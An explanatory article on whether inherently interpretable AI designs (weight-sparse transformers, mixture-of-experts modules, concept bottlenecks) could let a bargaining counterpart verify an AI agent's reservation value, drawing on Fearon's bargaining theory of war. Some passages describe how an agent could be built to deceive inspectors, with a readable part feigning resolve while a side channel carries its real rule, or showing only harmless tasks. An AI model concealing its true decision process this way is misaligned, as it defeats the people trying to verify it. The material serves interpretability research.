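# Inherently interpretable AI agents and the verification of goals in bargaining

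## Why a bargaining partner would want to read an AI agent

An AI system is inherently interpretable when its designers built it so that the parts a reader can understand are the parts that compute its output. Examples include a short program that states its rules in ordinary code and a neural network that has to pass its prediction through a layer of named concepts. Most large AI systems are not inherently interpretable, because training sets their billions of numerical weights without regard to legibility. Researchers study these systems with post hoc interpretability, the family of methods for explaining trained networks that weren't designed to be read.

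In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) count a readable component as intrinsic if it is part of the model's computation, so that changing it directly changes the output. Post hoc tools work from outside that computation. Some perturb the input and fit a simpler model to the resulting changes. Others train a separate classifier to detect a concept in the network's internal state, which can show that the information is present without showing that the network uses it. Sparse autoencoders rewrite the internal state as a combination of a few features, but reproduce it only approximately. Researchers can get closer to what causes the output by changing the internals and observing the effect, though Gao and colleagues consider the findings too fine-grained to combine easily into an account of the whole model.

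When an AI agent negotiates on its owner's behalf, its counterpart (the other party to the bargain, human or AI) wants to check the agent and so has a reason to want it legible. Most other reasons for wanting a legible system concern errors, as when an engineer or a regulator wants to know why the system went wrong. The counterpart would most like to know the agent's reservation value, which is the payoff the agent expects without a deal and so the least it would accept in one. This is usually private information, meaning that one party knows it and the other cannot observe it. For example, a seller who asks for 100 but would take 80 has an obvious reason to keep the lower figure private.

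### Why parties fight when a deal would suit both

The standard account of how private information affects bargaining comes from the study of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational leaders ever go to war instead of settling. War is costly, so both sides would have done better to agree beforehand to whatever settlement the war ends in.

Two states, A and B, dispute something they can divide, and A's share is x, a number between 0 and 1. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p, and fighting costs A an amount c<sub>A</sub> and B an amount c<sub>B</sub>. If both are risk-neutral, A expects p − c<sub>A</sub> from a war and accepts any share above that, while B accepts any division that leaves A less than p + c<sub>B</sub>. Both therefore prefer any x between p − c<sub>A</sub> and p + c<sub>B</sub> to war. The width of this range is c<sub>A</sub>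 + c<sub>B</sub>, so it is never empty as long as fighting costs anything. Fearon gives the case of two parties who can split $100 or pay $20 each to fight for all of it at even odds. Each expects $30 from the fight, so any split that gives each at least $31 leaves both better off.

Since the range exists, an explanation of war has to identify what stops the parties from settling inside it. Fearon found two mechanisms convincing. The first is the inability to commit. A deal that suits both sides today may still fail because one of them will be able to break it tomorrow. Reading the other side's goals does little on its own to solve this problem, since both sides may understand each other perfectly and still be unable to bind themselves. The second mechanism is private information together with an incentive to misrepresent it. Without that incentive, the parties would have good reason to tell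 each other what they know, because doing so would reveal a deal. The incentive exists because each side also wants a good share of the prize, and a party that seems more willing to fight gets a better offer.

Fearon illustrates this with July 1914. On 18 July the German secretary of state, Jagow, wrote to his ambassador in London that there was certain to be "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threatening language or military measures against Serbia. The warning was accurate but did little to change the German leaders' beliefs, because they knew Russia would have said the same thing if it had been bluffing.

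### Dividing a prize with an opponent of unknown resolve

In a simple example of this mechanism, two agents divide a prize worth 1. The proposer makes a single offer, and the responder accepts it or fights. Both know that each would win a fight with probability 0.5. Fighting lowers the proposer's payoff by 0.1. It lowers the responder's payoff by 0.1 if the responder is "resolute" and by 0.4 if it is "averse". The responder knows its own type, but the proposer knows only that the two types are equally likely.

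A resolute responder expects 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 from a fight and an averse one expects 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, so these are their reservation values. If a responder accepts an offer equal to its reservation value, the proposer's only sensible offers are 0.4, which both types accept, and 0.1, which the averse type accepts but the resolute type fights. An offer between the two gives the averse type more without stopping the resolute type from fighting, and an offer below 0.1 makes a fight certain.

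| What the proposer does | Its payoff if the responder is averse | Its payoff if the responder is resolute | Average payoff | Encounters that end in a fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offers 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 (fight) | 0.65 | Half |
| Offers 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | None |
| Reads the type, then offers 0.1 or 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.75 | None |

The proposer therefore makes the low offer, because it does better on average by gambling. Half of all encounters then end in a fight that destroys 0.2 of value, 0.1 on each side, even though neither side is stupid or spiteful.

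The gamble is worth taking whenever the proposer thinks the chance of an averse responder is above 0.4. At even chances, it is worth taking whenever the proposer's own cost of fighting is below 0.2. This agrees with Fearon's proof that, when possible costs vary continuously, a proposer whose own costs are small enough always does best with a demand that carries some risk of war. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, objects that his conditions are necessary for conflict but not sufficient, and that explaining a particular war is like explaining why a coin landed heads. The example supports both points. If the proposer puts the chance of an averse responder at 0.3, the private information is still there but no fight ever happens. At even chances fights do happen, and which encounters end in one depends only on the responder's type. This is a mild objection for someone deciding how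 to build agents, since they care more about the rate of fights over many encounters than about the cause of any single one.

The responder cannot credibly just say which type it is. If the proposer believed such statements and offered 0.4 to anyone who claimed to be resolute, an averse responder would make the same claim and gain 0.3. The proposer would therefore learn nothing from the claim and go back to offering 0.1. Fearon proved a version of this for his model. As long as the proposer does not choose at random among demands, announcements that do not themselves affect payoffs change neither its demand nor the risk of war. He allows that such announcements can matter in some other bargaining settings. An announcement can carry information if making it requires a sacrifice that an averse type would be unwilling to make. States mobilise troops for this purpose. However, the signals that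 best separate the resolute from the averse create a real danger of war, so the parties may have to accept some of the risk they hoped to avoid in order to get the information.

A proposer that could read the responder's type would not need statements or signals. It would offer 0.4 to the resolute type and 0.1 to the averse type, and there would be no fights. In this version of the game, the proposer gets all the gain from avoiding fights. Its average payoff rises from 0.65 to 0.75, while each type of responder gets the same payoff as it would without being read. A bargaining partner would therefore want to read an agent, but the agent's owner has no reason in this example to allow it.

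### Strength is not the unknown

The proposer in the example knows the exact odds of winning but not how much the responder minds losses. If the responder staged an impressive display of its abilities, the proposer would still believe that the odds were even and would still offer 0.1. Fearon likewise argued that states can agree completely on their relative power and still go to war because one of them is unsure of the other's costs. He was disagreeing with the historian Geoffrey Blainey, who had argued that states which agree on their relative power are very unlikely to fight.

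Verifying an agent's capabilities and verifying its goals are separate tasks. In some disputes, capabilities are what matter. If each party to the $100 dispute were sure of winning, each would expect $80 from a fight, and no division of $100 gives both that much. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could win, whereas the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Evidence of Japan's strength might have moved the Russians towards a compromise. Japan could not supply it, partly because the Russians had no reason to believe announcements about the quality of Japanese forces, and partly because explaining how it planned to win would have made winning less likely.

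Capability is in one respect easier to demonstrate than resolve. An agent that performs a difficult task proves that it can do at least that much, though it may be hiding more. No comparable performance proves resolve. Agents that are willing to fight and agents that aren't can both refuse a low offer for a while in the hope of a better one, and only the start of a fight shows for certain which type an agent is. Fearon remarks that leaders in a crisis very often revise their view of an opponent's willingness to fight, but that he knew of no clear case in which they took a tough bargaining stand as evidence of greater military strength.

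### What a reservation value is made of

The responder's reservation value in the example looks like a single number that one could look up. It is the result of a small calculation, and the calculation has several inputs. In general form:

reservation value = (chance of winning × value of winning) + (chance of losing × value of losing) − cost of fighting

Preferences over outcomes enter the model through both the values and the cost. Fearon points out that his cost terms measure harm relative to how much the party cares about what is in dispute. An agent that would suffer the same damage as the resolute responder but cared half as much about the prize would have a cost of 0.2 and a reservation value of 0.3. To know how far an agent will go, a counterpart therefore needs to know how the agent weighs the things it values against each other, as well as what those things are.

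Capability enters through the chance of winning, but the agent bases its calculation on its belief about that chance and, more broadly, about what will follow if there is no deal. Suppose the resolute responder thinks it would win with probability 0.8, while the proposer still thinks the odds are even. The responder now wants at least 0.7 and the proposer at least 0.4. These demands add up to 1.1, more than there is to divide, so no deal is possible. If either persuaded the other that its estimate was right, the minimum demands would total 0.8 and a deal would be possible again. A counterpart that had read the responder's preferences perfectly but knew nothing of its beliefs would still misjudge its reservation value by 0.3.

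The components are thus preferences, beliefs about what happens without a deal, and capability. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists similar uncertainties as relevant in bargaining: how much other agents value the possible agreements, what their outside options are, and what they believe about others.

In the example, a rule could prevent every fight without better reading. If it fixed the split at 0.6 for the proposer and 0.4 for the responder, both types would accept; fights occur only because the proposer is free to choose a worse offer. In many bargains no such rule exists. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved this in 1983 for a buyer and a seller who each privately know what a good is worth to them, where neither can be certain beforehand that the buyer values it more. If both are free to walk away, both disclose only what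 serves them, and no outsider adds money, no rules can guarantee that every trade that would benefit both takes place. Fearon took the result to suggest that private information does more harm when the range of acceptable deals is narrow.

The theorem assumes that the valuations are private. It still applies when bargainers are more capable, because a capable buyer has the same reason as any other to understate its valuation. Hammond and colleagues conclude that general advances in AI may not fix such bargaining failures, since they come from strategic incentives rather than a lack of ability. The assumption would no longer hold if one side could verify the other's valuation.

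### How the question reached AI

Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a research agenda written mostly at the AI company DeepMind, put understanding of other agents first among the capabilities that cooperation needs. They argue that an agent can rarely work out another's strategy by watching it, since strategies are unobservable, far too numerous to search, and open to misrepresentation. It often does better to learn what produces the behaviour, such as preferences and beliefs. Even when everyone is honest and wants the same thing, preferences can be computationally intractable to state, and people may lack conscious access to their own. They also adopt Fearon's distinction between information problems and commitment problems. They illustrate commitment problems with the Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual understanding doesn't help because each player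 does better by defecting whatever the other does.

*When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton) gives the clearest application to conflict between AI systems. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system with human-level ability at all kinds of tasks. There are grounds for optimism, because software can do things that states cannot. An AGI could let a counterpart inspect a copy of it. Where agents are programs, each could read the other's code before acting. An agent with a weakness to hide might reveal its private information only to a counterpart that had met certain conditions. If all this worked, the fights in the prize example would not happen.

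Clifton gives several reasons why AI agents might not be transparent to one another. An agent's willingness to fight may depend on so many factors that others could discover it only by running simulations that take a lot of computation, in which case the agent would have no compact quantity to disclose. Early systems may also become able to start destructive conflicts before they can examine one another's workings or design successors that others can examine. Even agents that could build more transparent successors might find the work so slow and difficult that whoever stopped to do it would fall dangerously behind.

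For that last reason, Clifton and his co-workers Martin and DiGiovanni worry that developers may lock in architectures that make disclosure impossible. A developer chooses an architecture for its performance and price, when no counterpart is asking to inspect anything. By the time the agents built on it face opponents with whom a fight would be damaging, replacing it may be too slow or too risky. It is hard to say how likely this is. If agents can easily be made legible later, or if other kinds of checking turn out to be good enough, little depends on the early choice. If neither holds, that choice will determine which bargains are possible.

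### Three tests for a readable design

A design for bargaining should first of all expose the agent's goals. The proposer in the prize example needs to know how the responder weighs a loss against a gain, since this separates the averse responder from the resolute one, and what the responder expects to happen if the talks fail. The proposer would have no use for tracing how a network adds two numbers or recognises a threat, which reveals something about what the network can do.

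It matters just as much whether the readable part governs behaviour. Gao and colleagues' criterion requires that changing the readable component should change the output, but it allows other things to change the output too. They therefore count as intrinsic some hybrid designs with a side channel, a path that carries information to the output without passing through the named concepts, and they say these designs trade some fidelity for performance. That trade may satisfy an engineer looking for bugs, but it is riskier for a counterpart, because the owner of an averse agent gains 0.3 if the agent passes for resolute. The owner could try to get that gain by building an agent whose readable part displays resolve while the side channel carries the rule it really follows.

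The remaining test of a readable design is the largest scale at which anyone has built it. Gao and colleagues recount that models transparent by construction have historically lacked the expressive power for complex language tasks. They believe that recent work has eased this limitation, although for some of the methods they survey, the published results come only from fairly small models. A negotiating agent has to follow what the other side says, foresee the consequences of an agreement and plan for the case where there is none. If a readable design cannot yet do these things, an owner with something at stake will use an opaque agent instead.

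## The case for sparse and modular networks

An ordinary language model is dense, meaning that almost every connection weight is nonzero and each neuron (a unit that computes one number from its inputs) connects to thousands of others. In a sparse network, most weights are exactly zero, so a reader has far fewer connections to follow. Modular designs usually keep dense weights but divide the network into parts that handle different inputs or tasks. Sparse training is attractive for bargaining because the designer doesn't have to list the relevant concepts beforehand, and nobody has a complete list of the considerations that make an agent walk away from a deal.

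### Why dense networks are hard to read

A single neuron in a dense language model typically responds to many unrelated inputs. One leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using overlapping patterns of activity across several neurons, one pattern for each concept.

Two neurons can hold three concepts in this way. Let concept A be the pattern (1, 0), B the pattern (−0.5, 0.87) and C the pattern (−0.5, −0.87). To test for a concept, the next layer multiplies the concept's pattern by the current activity, entry by entry, and adds up the results. If only A is present, the test for A gives 1 and the tests for B and C each give −0.5, so a rule that ignores negative results finds the right answer. If A and B are both present, their tests give only 0.5 each. If all three are present, the patterns cancel and every test gives 0. The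 scheme is efficient as long as the concepts seldom occur together, but it makes the neurons hard to interpret. The first neuron goes up by 1 for A and down by 0.5 for either B or C, so nobody could label it with one concept.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (*Sparse Transformer*, 2026) measured this kind of overlap in a model whose original units they knew. They trained a small language model in which only a few neurons could be active at once, then trained a dense component to reproduce part of its computation. Each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the original ones.

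Dense networks are partly legible. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the neurons in one type of layer give as sparse a description of a dense model's computation as the features that sparse autoencoders extract. This weakens the claim that a network must be sparse for anyone to trace a computation through it, but it doesn't show that the traces are short enough to understand.

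Weight sparsity is meant to discourage superposition. Spreading a concept over many neurons takes many connections, and a sparse network has too few to do this for every concept. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the approach as training a network with many more neurons, each with only a few dozen connections.

### Training with most weights at zero

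The main work on this idea is *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) by Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, who are not the Gao and colleagues who wrote the survey discussed above. They used transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each token it keeps a long list of numbers, whose entries are called channels. Its layers read from some channels and write to others. Attention layers bring information from earlier tokens to later ones, and the MLP layers between them work on one token at a time.

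Each training step updates the weights as usual, then keeps only the largest entries in each weight matrix, by absolute size, and sets the rest to zero. Because the update covers the zeroed weights too, a weight can return later if it grows large enough. Training starts with a dense network, and the permitted share of nonzero weights usually falls steadily over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models it ends at about 1 in 1,000. The team also limited activations, so that about a quarter of the units at each location could be nonzero at once. They left one component dense, a table that adjusts the prediction according to the latest token alone. Its meaning is obvious, and it means the sparse weights don't have to store which tokens often follow one another.

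The team trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks to test them. In each task, the model has to choose between two next tokens. In one, it has to choose whether to end a string with a single or a double quotation mark. In another, it has to keep track of whether a variable holds a set or a string, since this determines which operation can follow the variable's name.

To find the circuit for a task, the team attached a switch to every node. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to a channel. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained the switches to minimise the error on the task plus a penalty for every node left on. Because a switch is either on or off, it has no usable slope for training, so they substituted the slope of a smooth curve. A node that is off stays frozen at its average activity over the training data,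 so it carries no information about the current input but still sends the rest of the network a normal level of signal. The result is the smallest circuit the procedure can find that reaches a target loss, usually 0.15, which corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about 86%.

Gao and colleagues measured legibility by counting the edges in these circuits, where an edge is a nonzero weight connecting two nodes. They compared a sparse and a dense model that predicted code equally well. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller at any given task loss. These small circuits could do the tasks when everything else was frozen, and freezing only the circuits severely damaged performance. Drori's replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduces the main results but disputes whether the circuits match what the model computes.

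### A circuit that closes quotation marks

The clearest example is the circuit for closing a string, which has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Given the input `print("hello`, the model must predict whether the closing quotation mark is double or single.

An MLP at the start of the network uses two neurons to write to two channels. One channel is positive at any opening quotation mark, so it detects quotes. The other is positive at a double mark and negative at a single mark, so it classifies the type of quote.

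Much later in the network, an attention head (one of the units in an attention layer) uses both channels. A head compares a number at the current token (the query) with a number at each earlier token (the key), and takes most of its information from the tokens where the two match best. Here the key is the quote detector and the query is nearly constant, so the head always picks out the opening mark and skips `hello`. The information it copies from the mark (the value) is the type classifier's output. A positive value makes the model predict a double closing mark, and a negative value a single one.

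To test the claim that the query is constant, the team fixed it at one value across the whole training distribution. This raised the model's overall loss less than a fifth as much as removing the query did. They also counted 41 connections between the rest of the network and the circuit's two neurons and two attention channels. The explanation leaves out 32 of them.

One of the best arguments for sparse networks is that they make it easier to see how much remains unexplained. In a dense network, each component connects to thousands of others, so a reader who has explained one behaviour has little idea how much is left. In a sparse network, the unexplained connections are few enough to list. If the owner of a bargaining agent claimed that some component only detected threats, the counterpart could trace all its other outgoing connections to check whether it did anything else.

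### Predicting a failure from a circuit

The circuit for nesting depth supports this case more strongly, because the team could use it to predict how the model would behave on inputs they had not yet tried. The task is to close a Python list with `]` if the list is flat and with `]]` if it contains another list. The model detects opening brackets, and one attention head averages the detector's output over all the tokens so far. The model uses this average as its estimate of depth. A second head acts as a threshold and produces `]]` only when the estimate is high enough.

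Suppose, for illustration, that the detector outputs 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and that the threshold is 0.15. A flat list with one opening bracket in 10 tokens averages 0.1, and a nested list with two in 10 tokens averages 0.2, so the model closes both correctly. However, a nested list with two opening brackets in 40 tokens averages 0.05, so the model would likely close it as if it were flat. If an unmatched opening bracket appears in a comment before a flat list, the model would likely close the list as if it were nested, since two opening brackets in 12 tokens average about 0.17.

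Gao and colleagues found both failures. The complete model failed on long lists, as did the extracted circuit and dense models of similar ability. A counterpart in a negotiation needs this kind of inference because it can't test what the agent will do after the talks fail without letting them fail. If the counterpart understood the mechanism, it could work out the answer beforehand.

This circuit is also structured like a bargaining decision. One channel holds a quantity, and another component compares it with a threshold and picks one of two outputs. An agent that rejected every offer below its reservation value could work the same way, and anyone who found the threshold would have something close to the number that the proposer in the prize example wanted. So far this is only an analogy, because nobody has found such a circuit in a trained negotiator.

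Interpreting the circuit was also harder than a tidy description suggests. Its six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network. The team removed other components that seemed redundant, which have another 1,217 connections, and rescaled what remained to compensate. They doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without examples of the task. They only partly explain a third circuit, which tracks a variable's type. They chose all three because the circuits seemed simple, and spent about a day of a researcher's time on each.

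The need for task examples makes bargaining circuits harder to extract. A researcher who wants the circuit for closing strings can write thousands of strings with known correct endings. But to extract the circuit for walking away from a deal, the researcher needs situations that differ only in whether the agent should walk away, and constructing them requires already knowing a lot about the agent's preferences.

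### How far sparse training scales

Gao and colleagues found that larger models improved the trade-off between capability and legibility. When they widened a model and held the number of nonzero weights fixed, it predicted code better and its circuits became smaller. This is the main reason for optimism about the approach. Training on more data also improved prediction, but it generally made the circuits larger.

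The researchers could not keep their sparse models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, while the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has 124 million parameters. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run, so an agent built on one would need the extra computation for every decision. Much of this inefficiency comes from hardware. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 989 trillion operations a second on its matrix-multiplication units, which are designed for solid blocks of numbers, and about 60 trillion on its other units. Zeros scattered through a matrix usually keep a program from using the fast units efficiently.

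Gao and colleagues think better software could recover some of the lost efficiency, but they say weight-sparse networks are unlikely ever to match the efficiency of dense ones or reach frontier capability. They hope to build a series of readable models up to about the level of GPT-3 (2020), then look for the same mechanisms in frontier models. In a follow-up post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a member of the team calls interpretable pretraining a downside of the approach that they accept because it makes the circuits clean.

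Later work has not clearly moved the limit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still describes readability beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters as a challenge. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse model with 26.8 million active weights on ordinary web text and extracted circuits for four tasks. For two of the tasks, removing the circuit barely reduced performance or slightly improved it, so the extracted parts were not necessary for the behaviour. However, they used a mild version of the method that left about a third of the weights nonzero and did not limit activity, so the failure is weak evidence about models in which only 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

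Yan and colleagues compared this model with their own method, which starts from a trained dense model. They approximate each weight matrix W by a product AB, where A and B are sparse, so each unit between A and B reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. They applied this to single matrices in models as large as Qwen3.5-27B, but replacing one matrix leaves the rest of the model as opaque as before. In the smallest GPT-2, they replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices. After some further training, the result predicted text as well as their sparse-trained model, using less than 1% as much training text. If an owner deployed the replacement itself, the counterpart would be reading the network that makes the decisions, although only at the scale of GPT-2.

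Another way to use existing models is to make their attention sparse while keeping their weights dense. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) put a gate on every link through which one token can influence another and trained the model to close as many gates as possible without exceeding a set loss. OLMo-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, kept 0.44% of its links while its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. Nobody has made weight sparsity work at close to this scale. Sparse attention makes it much easier to see which earlier words influenced a decision, but what the MLPs did with those words is still hard to trace because their weights are dense.

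### Bridges to dense models

Gao and colleagues tried to avoid the large amount of compute that sparse models need by linking one to an existing dense model. They train the sparse model together with bridges, placed before each attention layer and each MLP. Each bridge is a pair of simple maps, one translating the dense model's internal activity into the sparse model's and the other translating it back. Training penalises translation errors. It also runs hybrids that begin in one model and finish in the other, and penalises any difference between their predictions and the dense model's.

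They tested the result on four-layer models by changing one channel in the sparse model and using the bridge to apply the change to the dense model. When the input was a double-quoted string, they set the sparse model's quote-type channel to its value for a single-quoted string. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply. Changing a channel that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon also moved the dense model in the expected direction, though less strongly.

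A bridge is less attractive to a counterpart than a sparse model that makes the decisions itself. The dense model still makes the decisions and the sparse model translates it, so the counterpart depends on the translation being right in exactly the cases that matter. A bridge could still be worthwhile, because the sparse model would need to cover only a narrow range of behaviour and so would be easier to build. Gao and colleagues did not build such a narrow model, but they suggest deception, refusal and goal-seeking as candidates and say that it might help developers argue that a system is safe.

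### Reading individual weights

A circuit explains what part of a network does on one task, but that part may do something else on other inputs. An agent's owner could exploit this by showing a counterpart only tasks on which the agent looks harmless. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) therefore asked, in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, whether a person can understand what a single weight does across all the kinds of text the model was trained on.

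They set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model looked at those places and wrote up to 100 candidate rules, in the form of short Python functions, for when the weight matters. To score a rule, they removed the weight everywhere and then restored it only where the rule applied. The share of the damage that this repaired is the rule's recovery. They also restored the weight only where the rule did not apply, and called the share repaired the inverse. The score is:

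score = the smaller of recovery and (1 − inverse)

A weight counts as interpretable if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of all tokens. The limit on tokens excludes the rule "always", which would recover everything without explaining when the weight matters. One interpretable weight in the OpenAI code model matters when the current token is `import` or `from`. Restoring it at those tokens repairs all the damage, and restoring it everywhere else repairs none.

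The table gives the share of sampled nonzero MLP weights that passed, first on one fresh sample of text and then reliably across ten.

| Model | One fresh sample | Ten fresh samples |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code by Gao and colleagues | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories by Drori | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense counterpart of Drori's model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 5.0% | 0.4% |

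The abstract of the conference version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives only the more generous range, 17–35% against 5–9%. Under the stricter test, the gap between sparse and dense models is wider, but at least 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model still have no reliable explanation. The share explained rises to about a quarter among the weights with the largest effects. The absolute figures vary by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model writes the rules, but the ranking of the four models stays the same.

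The rules describe when a weight matters but not what it does. Most depend on a single token, and few depend on tokens more than two or three positions away. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim note that the rules cannot express meanings such as whether a phrase refers to a person, and cannot easily track a state through a long text, so their figures are a lower bound on how much is interpretable. The rules would probably fail to describe a weight that mattered only when the other side seemed to be bluffing, even if its role were clear.

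### Networks divided into modules

Modular designs aim to show which part of the network handled an input, which is a coarser kind of legibility. They usually take the form of a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Developers adopted this design because it saves computation, and they normally train the router to spread the work evenly. As a result, an ordinary expert doesn't specialize in a particular subject, and its neurons mix unrelated concepts as much as those of any dense network.

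In their survey of readable designs, Gao, Meng and colleagues describe two attempts to change this. MoE-X simplifies the inside of each expert with an activation function that sets many of its units to exactly zero. Monet uses very large numbers of experts, so that each can specialise in something close to a single concept. Storing hundreds of thousands of separate experts would take too much memory, so Monet assembles them from shared parts. For example, 500 first halves and 500 second halves would give 250,000 combinations. The drawback is that training becomes sensitive to the router, which may overload some experts and leave others idle. The survey counts Monet among the designs tested only at small or moderate scale, though its published models have up to about 4 billion parameters, far more than any readable weight-sparse model.

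Sparse and modular networks localise knowledge of subjects and types of text. If an expert becomes active mainly on contract law, someone inspecting the network can tell when the agent is using its knowledge of contracts and can switch that knowledge off. But the agent's goal for the contract could be spread across every expert that contributes to the decision.

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud et al., 2024) introduced a method that lets the designer choose where in a network a capability develops. The designer labels some of the training examples, and training on those examples updates only a chosen region of the network. The corresponding capability should then develop in that region, and deleting the region should remove it. Cloud and colleagues used this to remove selected knowledge from language models with fewer than a billion parameters. The method determines where a capability is but doesn't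 make the region easier to interpret. A counterpart would also have to trust the owner's account of the labels and the training, or have some way to check it.

### Whether any of these networks has goals

None of the work described here on sparse weights, sparse attention, bridges or individual weights has used an agent with its own goals. The networks were trained to predict the next token of code, stories or web text. The closest experiment elsewhere, by Cloud and colleagues, used a simple agent in a grid world that could head for two kinds of target. They used gradient routing to place the behaviour for each target in its own module, so they knew where each behaviour was and could steer the agent by choosing the module. The experiment did not measure how much of one target the agent would give up for the other, and a reservation value depends on that trade-off.

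One circuit in the model that Korznikov and colleagues built represents a character's desire, but could easily be mistaken for a goal of the model itself. Given the words "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicts "eat", and 11 neurons are enough to reproduce nearly all of its confidence. One of them represents Jack's hunger, which helps the model predict the story. When the team forced that neuron to a strongly negative value, "eat" became much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" became more likely. A negotiating agent would need similar neurons to model its opponent, so a counterpart that found a representation of a desire would still have to establish whose desire it was.

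leogao's forum post *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) announced the OpenAI work. In a comment on the post, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to the goals and principles behind important decisions, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

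## The case for concept bottlenecks

A reader of a sparse network has to work out what each unit stands for. With a concept bottleneck, the designer starts by writing a list of concepts, such as "payment would be late", and builds the network so that its prediction has to pass through them. The drawback is that somebody has to write the list.

### From input to concepts to output

Koh and colleagues gave the concept bottleneck its standard form in 2020. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 works, describes two stages. An encoder, usually a large neural network, turns the raw input into one number per concept, which measures how strongly that concept is present. A predictor then computes the output from those numbers alone. Designers usually make the predictor linear so that a person can follow it, and leave the encoder opaque.

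Training requires two kinds of label for each example: the correct output and the concepts that are present. The prediction loss measures how far the output is from the correct one, and the concept loss measures how far the encoder's numbers are from the concept labels. A designer who trains both stages together minimises their weighted sum:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × concept loss

The number λ sets how much the concept labels count in training. If λ were zero, training would reward only correct outputs, and the slot named "payment would be late" could end up holding any information that helped produce them.

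### Reading a decision from three concepts

Suppose an agent has to accept or refuse a share of a prize, and its bottleneck has three concepts: the share on offer (from 0 to 1), whether payment would be late (0 or 1), and whether the other side has broken past agreements (0 or 1). Its predictor is:

score = 5 × share − 1 × late − 1.5 × broken − 2

The agent accepts if the score is above zero. Each concept contributes its value times its weight. For a share of 0.7, paid late, from a party with a clean record, the sum is:

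| Concept | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share on offer | 0.7 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Payment would be late | 1 | −1 | −1.0 |
| Has broken past agreements | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Constant | | | −2.0 |
| **Score** | | | **0.5** |

The agent accepts. If a reader changes the third concept to 1, the score falls from 0.5 to −1.0 and the agent refuses. Knab and colleagues consider this kind of correction one of the main attractions of the design, because it updates the output without retraining.

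A counterpart could learn more from the formula. With prompt payment and a clean record, the score is zero at a share of 0.4, so the agent accepts anything above that. Late payment raises the minimum by 0.2, and a record of broken agreements raises it by 0.3. The counterpart would then know the worst terms the agent accepts in each situation and how the agent trades delay against money, but not the reasons for the weights. The weight of −1.5 on a record of broken agreements might reflect a belief that the other side will probably break this agreement too, or a strong dislike of being cheated.

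The example also shows where the design can fall short. The encoder determines who counts as having broken past agreements, and nobody can read how. The three concepts may also be incomplete. As Knab and colleagues explain, the design assumes that the concepts contain everything in the input that matters to the output. If the agent's decision should depend on whether the deal will be public, and no concept covers this, the information is either lost, which makes the decision worse, or leaks into the value of another concept. Adding concepts reduces this problem but gives the reader more to inspect.

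### The first bottlenecks in language models

In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) brought the design to language models of useful size, starting with text classification. For Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops, they used ChatGPT to generate 248 concepts that would suggest a positive or negative review. A separate model scored each review by how similar its text was to each concept. They trained a concept layer on those scores, with a linear predictor on top.

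When the team removed the concept "overpriced", the predictions for 2,726 test reviews changed from negative to positive. A separate language model classified 2,162 of those reviews (79%) as complaining about price. Removing the concept therefore had roughly the effect its name suggests, and it measured how often the prediction depended on price.

These classifiers came within 0.6 percentage points of ordinary ones on all four datasets, and slightly exceeded them on two. Part of that accuracy comes from a correction to the concept labels, which sets a concept to zero whenever it belongs to a different class from the example. "Overpriced" belongs to the negative class, so a glowing review that mentions high prices is labeled as if it didn't. On Yelp, the correction raised accuracy from 93.1% to 98.1%. The same correction would be harmful in a bargaining agent because it would remove the drawbacks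 of every deal the agent ought to accept from the training labels. A counterpart needs to know how the agent weighs those drawbacks to estimate how much worse a deal the agent would still accept.

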